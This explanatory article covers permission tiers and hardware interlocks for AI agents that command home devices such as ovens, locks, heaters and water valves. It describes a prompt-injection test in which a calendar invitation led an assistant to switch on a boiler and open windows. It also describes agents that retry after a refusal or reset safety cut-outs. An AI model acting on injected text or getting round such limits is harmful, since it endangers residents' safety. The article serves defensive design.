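# Permission Tiers and Hardware Interlocks for AI Agents That Command Connected Devices

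## How an agent's command reaches a device, and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that chooses and issues its own commands to fulfill a user's request or pursue a standing goal. Some of those commands now go to connected devices, which are household devices that accept commands over a network and change something physical, such as door locks, ovens, heaters, water valves and alarms. Users often cannot undo a mistake with these devices the way they can in a document or a calendar. If an agent unlocks a door by mistake, someone may have come in by the time anyone notices.

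Designers limit what agents can do to connected devices in two main ways. They sort device actions into permission tiers, which determine whether an agent may send a command unattended, needs a person's approval, or may not send it at all. They also build interlocks, mechanisms in the device that prevent or stop a dangerous state regardless of the command received. For example, a thermal switch cuts an oven's power when the casing overheats, whether the command came from an agent, a phone or someone pressing buttons.

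Most public information about how a request reaches a device comes from specifications, developers' documentation and a few published prompts. These describe which commands a platform or device should accept, but they cannot show how closely the ovens and locks already in people's homes match those descriptions.

### Six points on the route

A request passes six points on its way to the hardware, and someone can set a limit at each.

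| Point | Information available there | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The user's words, the conversation, anything else the agent has read | Agent developer |
| Agent software | The exact command, the tools on offer, the user's answer to a question | Agent developer, user |
| Home platform | The account and app behind the command, the type of device, the state of other devices | Platform company, user |
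| Network protocol | The identity and rights of the sending controller | Standards body, whoever administers the home network |
| Device controller | The device's own settings, state and sensors | Manufacturer, standards body |
| Motor, relay or valve | Heat, current, pressure or position | Manufacturer, standards body |

A check near the top of the table can use information about what the user wanted, while one near the bottom can use information about what is physically happening. No point has full information about both, which is the best argument for putting limits in more than one place.

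### "Heat the oven to 200 °C"

The language model receives this sentence together with instructions from the agent's developer and a list of devices. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) reproduces such instructions from a home-automation system in use. They require the model to return only a structured record that names the kind of device, the service (such as "turn on"), the particular device and any settings. For the oven, the record would hold the oven's name, a temperature service and the number 200. The instructions also forbid extra actions for devices the user did not mention, but this limit is only a sentence in the prompt. If the model does not follow it, nothing at this point stops the extra action.

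The model calls "tools", which are named functions with defined inputs, and ordinary code runs them. In Home Assistant, an open-source home platform, the code checks each call against a schema, which defines the fields a command may have and the values they can take. Home Assistant's built-in interface for language models offers no administrative tasks. Tools also have labels that show the model whether they only read information or can change something, and a tool without labels counts as the least safe kind. The labels inform the model's choice but don't block any calls. The schema blocks only malformed commands, so it would allow a valid command to heat an oven that has a plastic tray inside.

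*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose developers wrote each tool by hand and gave it a temporary access token, so that the user could withdraw access at once. They also left critical devices out of the test home. This kept the test safe, but the results do not show how the agent would have treated a critical device such as a lock.

The home platform keeps the inventory of devices and passes commands to them. Agents from other companies can connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for discovering and calling outside tools. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* explains that users can give an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT access to everything or only to the devices already open to voice assistants, and can make the main connection read-only. By default, the read-only option is off, and the main connection requires an administrator's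 account and offers every set of tools, including one that can perform any action in the system. A user who wants to give the agent less access can keep the oven off the list and write a script that, for example, preheats it to 180 °C and turns it off after an hour. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* explains how to give the model that script as a tool.

Platforms also check the values in commands. Google's *Smart Home TemperatureControl Trait Schema* requires the temperature in a command to fall within the range stated for the device, and lists "valueOutOfRange" as one of the possible errors.

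An agent may try again after a platform refuses its command. *AIoT Smart Home via Autonomous LLM Agents*, by Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues, describes SAGE, an experimental agent that sends commands through Samsung's home platform, SmartThings. When SmartThings rejected a badly formed command, SAGE passed the error text back to the model, which often could correct the command and retry. This helps the user when the error is a mistyped temperature, but anyone designing a limit should assume that the agent will read the refusal and look for a command that the limit allows.

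From the platform, the command crosses the home network, often through Matter, an industry standard that lets devices and controllers from different makers work together. The Matter Handbook lists version 1.6, from June 2026, as the latest. In Matter, the oven command is called SetTemperature, and the sender needs the "operate" privilege to use it, according to the machine-readable copy of the standard kept by Pigweed, an open-source project for embedded software. This check applies to the controller that sends the message. If an agent and a phone app both work through the same hub, the oven receives the same message from the same sender, so no rule at this point can treat the agent differently from the app.

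The oven's controller, a small computer on its circuit board, then checks the number again. According to Matter.js, an open-source implementation that reproduces the standard's wording, the target must lie between the device's minimum and maximum and, if the device has steps, must fall on one of them. An oven with a range of 50 to 250 °C in steps of 5 would accept 200 but refuse 203 or 300. The manufacturer chooses the minimum, maximum and step. In a software library from the chip maker Espressif, they are set in the line of code that starts the device up, and they default to −10 °C, 32 °C and 0.5 °C. An oven maker has to replace these defaults, which would suit a refrigerator.

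If the command passes, a relay closes and current flows through the heating element. An interlock responds to the actual heat, which can differ from the target the command set.

### "Unlock the front door"

This request to unlock the front door is easy for the language model to interpret because there is only one front door and the verb is clear. The command would also pass a schema check, so any limit has to be based on the sensitivity of unlocking a door.

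The platform can block the command. Google does this for the outside agents it admitted in September 2026, as Constantin reported in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (2026). If the command reaches a Matter lock, the lock may be in a state in which it processes no remote commands, or it may require a PIN in each one, according to Matter.js. Wrong PINs sent remotely count towards the same limit as wrong codes entered at the keypad. The limit can be set from 1 to 255 attempts, and once it is reached, the lock disables code entry for up to 255 seconds. An agent that automatically retries a wrong PIN could therefore trigger this shutdown.

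Once the door has been unlocked, the lock can also relock itself after a set number of seconds, and a door-position sensor can report whether the door is open. None of the controls at the lock check who is outside.

A PIN stops an agent only while the agent doesn't have it. A user who gets tired of typing the PIN and saves it in the agent's memory removes that check, and the lock will still accept the PIN.

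### Unattended, confirmed, barred

In the unattended tier, the agent sends commands without asking anyone, for example to read a thermometer or dim a lamp. In the confirmed tier, a person must explicitly approve each command before the device carries it out. In the barred tier, the agent cannot send the command at all, and the person has to use the key, the keypad or an app. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) also recommends running low-risk actions automatically and requiring stronger approval as actions come closer to physical safety or privacy. It cites HearthNet, a system in which the agent needs an authorization that expires. This falls somewhere between the first two tiers, since the person approves a period of time rather than a particular command.

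A tier is a policy that a designer can enforce at several points between the agent and the device. Claude asks for permission before it uses a Home Assistant tool, so the check happens in the agent's own app. The user can also choose "always allow", which tends to weaken tiers because the permission applies to the whole tool, and one tool can control many devices. Someone who chooses it while dimming a lamp may also have allowed the agent to control the space heater without asking.

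Clarifying questions address the risk of misunderstanding, which makes them different from confirmations. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for home agents, instructs the model to act directly when a request has only one reasonable meaning and otherwise to reply with a single question. *AdaHome* (2026), a home assistant that runs on small local models, likewise asks the user to confirm ambiguous commands. Neither rule would delay "unlock the front door", because its meaning is clear. Developers also have a reason to keep questions rare. Rivkin and colleagues found that a tool for questioning the user could make SAGE over-cautious, and they wrote its prompts to discourage overuse.

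Users disagree about how much access to give an AI. In *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup*, Bhutani (2026) connected Claude to his home with a long-lived access token. Of the 396 votes in a poll attached to the article, 30 percent favored giving an AI full access, 35 percent read-only access with guardrails, 19 percent access for troubleshooting only, and 16 percent no access. The voters were self-selected readers of a technology site, so the split is weak evidence about households in general.

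### The same act, harmless or dangerous

Sorting commands by device, with lights treated as safe and locks as unsafe, is too coarse. The same motor locks and unlocks a door, but unlocking it by mistake exposes the house, while locking it by mistake usually means somebody has to walk to the door.

Turning a cooktop off differs from turning it on in much the same way, and Matter has a feature for this case. According to the definition reproduced in Matter.js, a device with the "OffOnly" feature must support the Off command and must not support On or Toggle, which reverses the device's current state. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter Device Library Specification* (2025) requires the feature for cooktops "due to safety requirements". It is meant for someone who has gone out and left the cooktop on. Off is not always the safer command, though, because turning off a heating system is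 dangerous on a night cold enough to freeze the pipes.

Sometimes a safe command and a dangerous one differ only in a number. A thermostat command for 20 °C has the same name, sender and form as one for 35 °C, so a tier that covers all "set temperature" commands either asks the user to confirm ordinary changes or lets dangerous ones through. A designer can split the command by range, for instance by letting the agent set 16 to 23 °C unattended and requiring confirmation for anything higher.

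The state of the house is harder to write into a rule. A heater at 35 °C wastes electricity in an empty room, where there may be nobody nearby to smell scorching, but it endangers an infant sleeping in the room. *From Ideal to Real* (2026) uses a language model to imitate a resident in safety tests of smart homes, and gives the simulated home three modes, "sleep", "away" and "home". A real platform may have a similar setting, but it may be wrong if a guest is upstairs or someone left a phone behind.

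Device makers have started to give devices some of this context. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, the industry body behind Matter, acknowledges in *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control* that thermostats may act on commands "without much context". Version 1.6 lets a platform send a time-limited suggestion instead. The thermostat compares the suggestion with the user's preferences, current conditions and any recent manual change, and returns a reason if it does not comply. The feature covers only comfort and energy in thermostats, and each manufacturer will decide when to adopt it.

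### Agent, automation and app

Fixed automations and phone apps have commanded household devices for years. A fixed automation follows a rule that someone wrote beforehand, such as turning on the hall light if the front door opens after sunset. The rule may be bad, but people can read it, and it can send only the commands it contains. With a phone app, a person chooses each command when sending it and usually has some idea of what is happening at home.

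An agent chooses commands that nobody specified in advance. Rivkin and colleagues report that the model in SAGE decided each step without hand-written decision logic, and they present this as the system's strength because users aren't limited to what its developers foresaw. Asked to set up the lights for Halloween, such an agent might dim them to orange and also play spooky music. But no one can review the agent's commands beforehand as they could a list of rules. SAGE could also write small programs that checked a condition every few seconds and started the agent again when the condition became true. A command could therefore go out hours after the request, when nobody is awake to confirm it.

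The second difference is that text can mislead an agent. In prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) reports tests in which the wording of a calendar invitation led Google's Gemini assistant to switch on a boiler and open windows. *PromptShield Home* (2026) extends the idea to agents with cameras and microphones, where the misleading signal can be something in the room rather than text typed by an attacker.

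An automation that switches a lamp at sunset reads no text, so text can't mislead it. An agent's model does read text, and text that misleads the model can also make it ignore a limit in its instructions. The text doesn't affect limits outside the model, such as a platform that doesn't offer the command, a PIN the agent doesn't have or a thermal switch in the oven.

### Which evidence answers which question

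Engineers can analyze a device to predict what it will do when it receives a bad command or loses power, at least for the faults they thought of. Standards and specifications define what a product should do. Platform rules describe what a company currently permits, and the company can change them.

Attack tests show that someone got past a particular PIN or presence check, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary homes. Surveys record which actions people and experts consider risky, not how often those actions lead to accidents. Studies of deployed apps can count how many have rights to device functions they don't need.

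Prototypes show that a check can work on the rules and homes its builders chose. Tests of language-model agents give error rates, but the scoring needs checking because most situations in a home call for no action. In the *PromptShield Home* tests, a program that never did anything would have been right 82 percent of the time. Only experiments and field data on people provide evidence of whether users think about a confirmation prompt or tap it by reflex. Disputes over manufacturers' limits show who loses when a limit blocks a legitimate use, and who is responsible for the damage after an owner has removed a limit.

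## Engineering analysis: interlocks that work whatever command arrives

In a simple electric heater, current from the wall passes through a thermal cut-out, a relay and the heating element in turn. A command can make the controller close the relay, but the element heats only if the cut-out is closed as well. If the heater gets too hot, the cut-out opens and the current stops, even if the controller keeps the relay closed.

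Circuit analysis like this predicts what a device will do if its parts match the design, but it can't show how many devices on sale do match. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice *GoveeLife and Govee Smart Electric Space Heaters Recalled* (2024) covered about 512,500 heaters in the United States. Tests had found that the heaters didn't meet UL 1278, the voluntary safety standard for such heaters, and that their wireless control features posed a risk of overheating and fire. The companies had received 113 reports of overheating, including seven fires, or about one report for every 4,500 heaters. This is probably an undercount, since many owners never report a fault. The notice does not name the faulty part, so it is unclear whether the heaters lacked a suitable cut-out or had one that acted too late.

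### What each interlock senses and cuts

The reset matters as much as the trip. If software can reset an interlock, an agent may be able to reset it too.

| Interlock | Responds to | What it cuts | Can software reset it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal fuse | Its own temperature | Current to the heater | No, someone must replace it |
| Self-resetting cut-out | Its own temperature | Current to the heater | It needs no reset, and closes again when cool |
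| Manual-reset cut-out | Its own temperature | Current to the heater | No, someone must press a button |
| Tip-over switch | Tilt, or loss of contact with the floor | Current to the heater | No, someone must stand the heater up |
| Microwave door switches | Door position | Power to the microwave generator | No, someone must close the door |
| Self-clean latch | Latch position and oven temperature | High heat, and access to the oven | Often yes, once the oven has cooled |
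| Thermocouple flame valve | Heat of the flame | Gas | No, someone must relight it |
| Electronic flame control | Current through the flame | Gas | For some faults |
| Temperature and pressure relief valve | Water temperature and pressure | Nothing, it lets water out | No, a spring closes it |
| Anti-scald mixing valve | Temperature of the mixed water | Part or all of the hot flow | No, it adjusts itself |
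| Motor force limit | Motor current or speed | Power to the motor | Usually, with the next command |

In one common type of thermal fuse, a solid pellet holds a spring-loaded contact closed. At a preset temperature the pellet melts, the springs relax and the contact moves away, according to DatasheetBank's copy of the manufacturer's datasheet, *DF Series 15 Amp Thermal Cutoffs*. How well the fuse protects a heater depends greatly on its position and the current it carries, according to the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Thermal-links* (2023). A fuse mounted a few centimeters from the hottest spot will open late.

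A resettable cut-out often contains a disc of two bonded metals. One metal expands more than the other, so the disc bends as it warms and, at a set temperature, snaps over and opens the contact. In the self-resetting type, the disc snaps back when it cools and closes the contact. If a blanket has fallen over the heater and the command to heat is still active, the heater will keep turning on and tripping under the blanket.

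Another type of cut-out stays open only while it has power, because a small heating element keeps the disc warm after it trips. Unplugging the appliance resets it, and so does switching a smart plug off and on. An agent trying to restart a dead heater could therefore reset this cut-out by accident.

Thermostats can use the same kind of disc for a different purpose. In CENELEC's *EN IEC 60730-2-9:2019/A1:2019* (2019), a European standard for temperature-sensing controls, a thermostat switches on and off to keep a temperature within a range, while a thermal cut-out acts only in abnormal conditions. When an agent sets a heater to 25 °C, it changes the thermostat's setting, but the cut-out's trip point should stay at its factory setting.

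A tip-over switch is often a plunger under the heater. The floor holds it in, and if the heater falls, the plunger springs out and breaks the circuit. Other heaters use a small weight or an electronic tilt sensor. The switch closes again when someone stands the heater up, so the heater may start heating again immediately. The switch does not protect against a curtain blowing onto an upright heater.

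Microwave ovens have unusually thorough door interlocks, designed so that when a switch eventually fails, the failure is harmless. Opening the door opens at least two switches that feed the microwave generator. A further switch monitors one of them. If the monitored switch has welded shut, opening the door creates a short circuit that blows the main fuse, and the oven won't run until someone repairs it.

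The door latch on a self-cleaning oven is less independent of software. The oven burns off grease at nearly 500 °C, so a motor drives a hook that locks the door, and switches signal when the hook is in place. In many ovens, the controller's software then allows the high heat and releases the latch once the oven has cooled enough. Both steps depend on that software being correct, so the latch is weaker evidence of safety than a fuse, even though it is also hardware.

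Some gas appliances, such as certain water heaters, have a thermocouple, a junction of two metals that generates a few hundredths of a volt when the flame heats it. That is enough for an electromagnet to hold the gas valve open against a spring, but not to pull it open. When the flame goes out, the junction cools and the spring closes the valve, typically within a minute. Someone then has to press the knob by hand to relight the flame, so no network message can restart the gas.

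Electronic burner controls replace the thermocouple with a metal rod in the flame. The control applies an alternating voltage to the rod, and because a flame conducts better in one direction than the other, a tiny direct current shows that the flame is burning. If the current stops, the control closes the gas valve within seconds and may go into lock-out, a state in which it will not restart.

Software can reset some lock-outs on Siemens's LMS14 burner control. The control's manual, hosted on ManualsLib, describes a lock-out that survives a power cut. The button on the unit can clear every fault, while a remote command can clear only certain ones. The installer can allow or block remote resets separately for four kinds of fault, including a flame fault. The manual also lists a limit of five remote resets in 15 minutes. This prevents rapid retrying but doesn't cap the total, so an agent that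 stayed within the limit could still send 480 resets in a day.

A closed water heater needs protection against pressure as well as heat. Water under pressure can stay liquid well above 100 °C, and if the tank then splits, some of the water flashes into steam and the tank can explode. A relief valve opens when its spring gives way at a set pressure or when its temperature probe pushes it open, commonly at about 10 bar or 99 °C in North America. The valve releases hot water but leaves the heater running, so the heater also has a cut-out for the current or gas.

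The mixing valve protects people at the tap. A wax capsule in the outlet expands when the water is too hot and moves a piston that admits less hot water and more cold. If the cold supply fails, a good valve shuts off the hot water. If an agent raises the tank from 50 to 65 °C, hot enough to scald within seconds, a shower with its mixing valve set to 48 °C still runs at about 48 °C.

A motor draws more current and slows down when it meets resistance. The controller of a garage door or motorized blind detects an obstacle by comparing the current or speed with a threshold, then stops or reverses the motor. The threshold is normally a number in software, and the next command usually starts the motor again. An agent that treats "blocked" as an error to retry could push a door against the same obstacle several times. A mechanical clutch that slips above a certain force would limit the force of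 each push without relying on software.

### Keeping protection away from the network

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) addressed connected appliances directly in April 2021. The order of protection in METI's *Guidelines for ensuring safety with the IoT connection* (2021) comes from ordinary product safety:

1. Inherently safe design removes the hazard or makes it smaller, for example with a heating element too weak to ignite cloth.
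2. Guards and protective devices, such as a thermal fuse, deal with the hazard that remains.
3. Information for use warns people about whatever risk is left.

A phone alert that the heater is about to start would belong mainly to the last step, so it is a poor substitute for a fuse.

METI applies this order to appliances that can run unattended, and advises against remote control of most others. It asks manufacturers to separate safety functions from communication lines. By its definition, the protection must work when communication fails and must not depend on software or data outside the home network, such as a manufacturer's cloud service.

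That definition covers a lost connection better than a harmful message. A cut-out made of a temperature sensor and a few lines of code can work with the router unplugged, yet a tampered update could disable it when the router is on. For this reason, METI recommends physical devices such as fuses rather than protective electronic circuits alone. If a manufacturer can't physically separate communication from protection, METI strongly recommends an independent circuit for each. If even that is impossible, the manufacturer should at least put them in separate software modules.

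A 2011 printer experiment shows why the preference is sensible. Researchers rewrote the software of an HP laser printer so that it continuously heated its fuser, the part that fixes toner to paper. The paper turned brown and smoked, but a thermal breaker shut the printer down before it caught fire, according to LWN's *Printer vulnerabilities via firmware update*. HP (2011) stated that a firmware change could not overcome the breaker. The breaker worked in that test even though the researchers controlled all the software, but the printer seems to have been ruined. One demonstration doesn't establish how reliable such breakers are across millions of products, but it does show that the right way to test an interlock is to give an attacker full control of the computer and check what still works.

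METI's guidelines are voluntary, but the sixth edition of IEC 60335-1, the general safety standard for household appliances, requires some of the same things. The testing company UL Solutions explains in *IEC 60335-1, Ed. 6, Annex U* that safe operation must not depend on remote communication, that the controls on the appliance must take priority over remote ones, and that network software must be separate from the appliance's other software. The annex does not apply to appliances that meet the standard's safety clauses without relying on software, which gives manufacturers a practical reason to use hardware protection such as a fuse.

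Buyers can't assume a new appliance follows these rules. The edition dates from 2020, but its European version, CENELEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2023), left the previous edition valid until the committees had updated the separate standards for each type of appliance.

### When the cut-out is a program

Manufacturers increasingly replace metal discs with sensors and software. The device then relies on functional safety, meaning safety that depends on a protective control working correctly when needed. IEC 60730, the standard for automatic controls, sorts control functions into classes A, B and C, which determine how much evidence a manufacturer must produce.

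Intertek (2026), a certification company, describes the classes by the harm at stake:

- **Class A:** nobody relies on the function for safety, so it needs no functional safety evaluation.
- **Class B:** the function prevents fire, electric shock or injury, and must keep people safe despite any single fault.
- **Class C:** the function prevents special hazards such as explosions, and must also tolerate a second fault. This generally takes two channels, or one channel with independent monitoring.

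Thermal Control Magazine gives timers and lighting controls as examples of class A, thermal cut-offs and washing-machine door locks as class B, and gas burner controls and the cut-outs of closed water heaters as class C.

The classes also depend on what else protects the user. *Software Classes*, from the chip maker Microchip, defines class B software as code that prevents hazards when something other than the software fails, and class C as code that prevents hazards without other protective devices. An older edition of the appliance standard (IEC, 2001) required class C wherever a software failure alone would cause a hazard. A heater's program may therefore need to meet only class B if the heater has a separate thermal fuse, but could need to meet class C without one.

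Suppose the wire to a heater's temperature sensor breaks, and the program interprets the lost signal as "very cold". A badly designed heater would then run at full power. A class B control has to detect the impossible reading and switch the heater off. The evaluation includes deliberate faults, tests with electrical interference, and a review of how the company wrote and tested its software.

Class C hardware must meet stricter requirements. For gas burner controls, Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2023) lists at least two switching elements that directly cut power to the safety-relevant terminals, typically those of the gas valves. One relay with two contacts counts as a single element, because one jammed mechanism could hold both contacts closed. Two separate relays could still fail together if a large current welded both shut. One accepted remedy is a non-replaceable fuse in series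 with the relays, rated below 0.6 times their rated current so that it blows before they weld. For 5-amp relays, the fuse must be rated below 3 amps.

None of these classes covers whether a command was a good idea. Evaluators of a class B heater check whether it still shuts down when it overheats, but they don't treat a valid command to warm the bedroom to 35 °C as a fault. The limit on a command's value, such as the oven's maximum of 250 °C in the Matter example, may be in class A software that nobody evaluated for safety. Whoever sets an agent's permission tiers shouldn't count such a limit as an interlock without checking.

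### Updating a protective program

A software update can fix or break a cut-out program. UL Solutions gives a new software version for a self-cleaning oven as an example of a download that Annex U covers. The sender and the appliance must identify and authenticate each other as the standard requires, and cryptography must protect the exchange.

METI adds that, before release, the manufacturer should test that the update leaves functional safety intact. The appliance's current software version should be identified and the new version checked against it, which would catch errors such as an oven file sent to the wrong oven model. Cryptographic checks and redundant memory should keep the update authentic and complete, so that a power cut during installation doesn't leave a heater with incomplete cut-out software. If the appliance has to stop during the update, the manufacturer must have a way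 to notify the user and the remote operator.

A valid signature shows who issued the software and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the software is correct. The IEC's 2001 edition therefore already called for repeating the evaluation and tests when a change could affect protective circuits. A thermal fuse avoids this work because it has no software to update, but a manufacturer who chose the wrong trip temperature can correct it only by replacing hardware in every home.

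### How much a cut-out reduces the risk

For illustration, suppose an agent sends a heater 10 commands a day, and 1 in 1,000 is dangerously wrong. Suppose also that each dangerous command would overheat the heater if nothing intervened, and that an independent cut-out fails once in 10,000 demands.

- Dangerous commands: 10 × 365 ÷ 1,000 = 3.65 a year.
- Dangerous commands that get past the cut-out: 3.65 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000365 a year.

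That is about one failure in 2,700 years for one home, but 365 failures a year, or one a day, across a million homes with the same heater and agent. A manufacturer would probably find that unacceptable, so the agent's error rate still matters even with a good cut-out.

Thermal fuses suit rare events, so the demand rate also affects the choice of interlock. At 3.65 demands a year, a fuse would last about 100 days on average, and the owner would soon look for a way to bypass it. If requiring confirmation or barring commands stopped nine in ten of the dangerous commands, the fuse would face one every two or three years.

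The multiplication is valid only if the cut-out's chance of failure stays at 1 in 10,000 when a dangerous command arrives. This assumption can fail if one microcontroller runs both the network link and the cut-out. A malformed message might close the relay and then freeze the chip, so the program never reads the temperature again. An attacker who takes over the chip can turn on the heat and delete the cut-out in one step.

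Suppose that only 1 percent of the dangerous commands also disable the cut-out program. The yearly figure becomes:

3.65 × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.037

This is about 100 times the earlier result, or one failure in 27 years for a single home. If the program failed in ordinary use only once in a million demands instead of once in 10,000, the figure would fall only from 0.0369 to 0.0365, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared chip. Moving the cut-out to a separate circuit, or adding a thermal fuse, directly reduces that part of the risk.

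The assumption can also be wrong for independent hardware. A cut-out whose contacts have welded together will fail on the next demand and on every one after it. The average failure rate across many homes might still be 1 in 10,000, but the failures would be concentrated in a few homes that had no working protection, and the owners wouldn't know. Good designs therefore test the cut-out periodically or make its failure visible, as the microwave's extra door switch does.

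### Hazards with nothing out of range

Some dangerous situations produce normal readings. If an agent heats a sleeping infant's room to 35 °C, a cut-out inside the casing set to, say, 90 °C won't trip. The standards have a similar gap, as IEC 60335-1 generally doesn't cover children playing with an appliance or people who can't use it safely without supervision.

METI calls this kind of harm indirect damage, and its examples include heat stroke, children drowning and carbon monoxide poisoning. An appliance can cause such harm by stopping as well as by running. In one METI example, a user leaves home intending to control an appliance remotely, and a communication fault exposes someone still in the house to heat stroke.

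For these cases METI recommends "supportive safety functions", which it keeps separate from the main safety functions. An appliance might accept a lower maximum temperature from a remote operator than from someone at its controls, turn itself off some time after a remote start, or sound an alarm for anyone nearby. A remote maximum of 24 °C would have stopped the agent from heating the infant's room to 35 °C, and enforcing it requires no information about the infant. But it would also prevent someone away from home from setting 26 °C for a grandparent who wants it.

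METI also wants manufacturers to prevent remote operators from turning off child locks, interlocks and water supply locks. Commands to turn these off belong in the barred tier for every remote sender, agent or human. But METI warns against relying too much on the supportive functions, for instance by leaving an appliance on because it is supposed to turn itself off.

An interlock has even less to measure on a front door. The lock's motor draws the same current whether the person outside is the owner's sister or a burglar, so protection has to come from limits on who may send the unlock command and when.

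## Engineering analysis: what locks, valves and heaters do when power or network is lost

Front door locks, valves and heaters all need a fallback state for when no command can reach them, but no single state is safe for all of them. When the power fails, a gas valve should close, a valve that feeds fire sprinklers should stay open, and central heating should ideally keep running at a low setting.

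Engineers can work out a device's resting state from its springs, motors and batteries, and building codes require some resting states. Reports of past outages reveal failures that the designers missed, but none of this evidence shows how often devices end up in the wrong state.

### Locks: who can get in and who can get out

A fail-safe lock releases when it loses power, while a fail-secure lock stays locked from outside. Magnetic locks are always fail-safe, because an electromagnet on the frame holds a steel plate on the door only while current flows. An electric strike is a powered version of the metal part in the frame that catches the latch. A fail-secure strike holds the latch until current releases it, although a key usually still works from outside, according to iDigHardware's *Fail safe vs fail secure* (2012).

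Most powered locks are fail-secure, because otherwise every power cut would unlock the building. An electric strike on a fire door has to be fail-secure, because a "fail-safe" strike would release the latch when power is lost, and the door might not stay shut against the fire.

Both terms describe the outside of the door. People inside must be able to leave in either case, because someone escaping a fire may not have time to find a key or work out an unfamiliar lock. ICC's *2021 IBC Code and Commentary* (2021), which explains a model building code used in the United States, therefore requires exit doors to open from inside without a key, special knowledge or effort. For US workplaces, OSHA's *Design and construction requirements for exit routes* (2010) also prohibits any device on an exit door that could restrict emergency use if the device fails.

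With an electric strike, the inside handle pulls back the latch mechanically, but a magnetic lock has no latch, so it needs another way to release. If a sensor normally unlocks the door as people approach, ICC also requires a "push to exit" button within 5 feet (1.5 meters) of the door. The button must cut the magnet's power directly, independently of other electronics, and the door must stay unlocked for at least 30 seconds. An agent that kept sending "lock" could not keep the door locked when someone pressed the button.

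The residential code text on The Building Code Forum similarly requires houses to have at least one exit door that opens from inside without a key. Jaspector explains that a deadbolt with an inside thumb-turn meets this rule, but one that needs a key on both sides does not. A permission tier could reasonably let an unattended agent lock a door with a thumb-turn, but the same command could trap someone behind a double-keyed deadbolt.

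Many connected home locks stay in their last position when the batteries die, so they are neither fail-safe nor fail-secure. A battery-driven motor slides the bolt and needs power to move it in either direction. Kwikset's *On my Premis, if the batteries dies, will my lock stay locked?* confirms this for the Premis. If an agent unlocks the door for a cleaner and the batteries die before the lock relocks itself, the door stays unlocked until someone turns the bolt by hand.

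How someone gets back in after a lock loses power depends on the model. Schlage tells owners of its Encode locks to use the mechanical key. On another lock, a person can hold a 9-volt battery against two contacts to supply enough power to unlock it, but Allegion warns that the door then stays unlocked until someone replaces the batteries and relocks it. An agent should therefore check the battery level before unlocking a door, and refuse if there may not be enough charge to lock it again.

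### Valves: when closing is harmful

Like the thermocouple valve described earlier, a typical gas solenoid valve has a spring that closes it when the current stops, as in a power cut. The valve should rest closed because escaping gas is worse than a cold house.

A motorized water valve usually turns a ball inside the pipe and stays in position without power. Moen's *What happens if the power goes out, will I still have water?* explains that the Flo shutoff valve does not close in a power cut. The household keeps its water, but water will also keep flowing from any pipe that bursts during the outage.

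A battery in the valve may not be enough to make it close automatically during a power outage, because every part of the route from the leak sensor to the valve needs power. One of Sinopé's valves receives its commands through a gateway, a small box that relays radio messages. Sinopé's *What happens to my smart water valve* explains that this valve won't close automatically during an outage unless the gateway also has backup power and a rule for responding to leaks.

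A spring that closed the water valve whenever the power failed would prevent some floods, but it could also disable fire sprinklers. Some houses have "multipurpose" plumbing, in which the same pipes feed taps and sprinklers. The *2018 Seattle Residential Code* (City of Seattle, 2018) bans valves that would cut off a sprinkler, except for shutoffs that serve the home's entire water system. A connected valve on the main supply may qualify for that exception, even though an agent could close it while everyone is asleep.

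Moen tells installers not to put its valve on sprinkler systems. The City of Keller, Texas, requires a warning sign saying that a fire protection specialist must review the system before anyone adds an automatic shutoff valve. Their caution is justified. *US Experience with Sprinklers* (Ahrens, 2022) reports that sprinklers operated in 92 percent of the US fires from 2015 to 2019 that were large enough to activate them, and that the most common reason for failure was that the system was shut off before the fire. In an earlier fact sheet from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA, 2017), shutoffs accounted for 59 percent of failures to operate. These figures cover many kinds of buildings and don't show how many shutoffs involved connected valves.

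Boilers and water heaters can also need a continuous water supply. If a heater's controls fail, its relief valve releases hot water, and cold water has to replace it. Moen's *How does the Flo Smart Water Monitor and Shutoff respond* therefore recommends turning off the power to water heaters when the water will be off for a long time. McClure, in *Automatic Water Shut-off Valves*, advises keeping boilers and fire sprinklers off the automatic shutoff.

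### Heating: off or frost protection

The safe state for a portable heater is off. It should stay off when power returns, since a blanket may have fallen on it during the outage.

Central heating in a cold climate needs a minimum temperature instead, to keep pipes from freezing. The only pipe temperature in the sources here is for sprinklers. PNNL, a US national laboratory, recommends water-filled sprinkler pipes only where they can stay at or above 40°F (about 4°C).

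The thermostat has to be set higher than that, because a pipe in an outside wall can be much colder than the room. A thermostat can store this minimum itself and reject any lower setting.

Frost protection usually needs electricity because most gas boilers and furnaces depend on an electric pump, fan or igniter. In a long power cut, the household needs backup power or has to drain the pipes.

### Four kinds of loss

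A mains power cut often shuts down the router, so battery-powered devices keep running but lose their connection. For example, a battery-powered lock still accepts its stored codes but can't take remote commands, according to *What happens if my internet goes down or the power goes out*, a help page for a smart-home service.

If the home network fails, phones and agents can't reach devices that depend on it, but people can still use the keypad or wall thermostat. Losing only the internet connection is less serious for some homes. *How to keep your smart home running* (Fingas, 2026) explains that some products communicate through their own hubs and work without the internet, and that Matter also allows local control. An agent running on a company's servers would still lose contact with the house.

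When a cloud service fails, devices that rely on the manufacturer's servers stop responding, even if the home's power and internet still work. If an agent stops halfway through a task, every device stays online and continues with its last command, so the failure may go unnoticed.

The table gives reasonable resting states for each case. They are design judgments, and local codes may require something else.

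| Device | Mains power lost | Network or cloud lost | Agent stops halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic lock at a shared entrance | Released | Locked from outside, exit button works | Locked from outside, exit button works |
| Battery-driven front door bolt | No change, key and keypad work | No change, key and keypad work | Locks after a set delay |
| Gas burner valve | Closed | Under the appliance's own control | Under the appliance's own control |
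| Main water valve, no sprinklers | Open, closes on a leak if it has backup power | Open, closes on a leak | Open, closes on a leak |
| Pipe that feeds sprinklers | Open | Open | Open |
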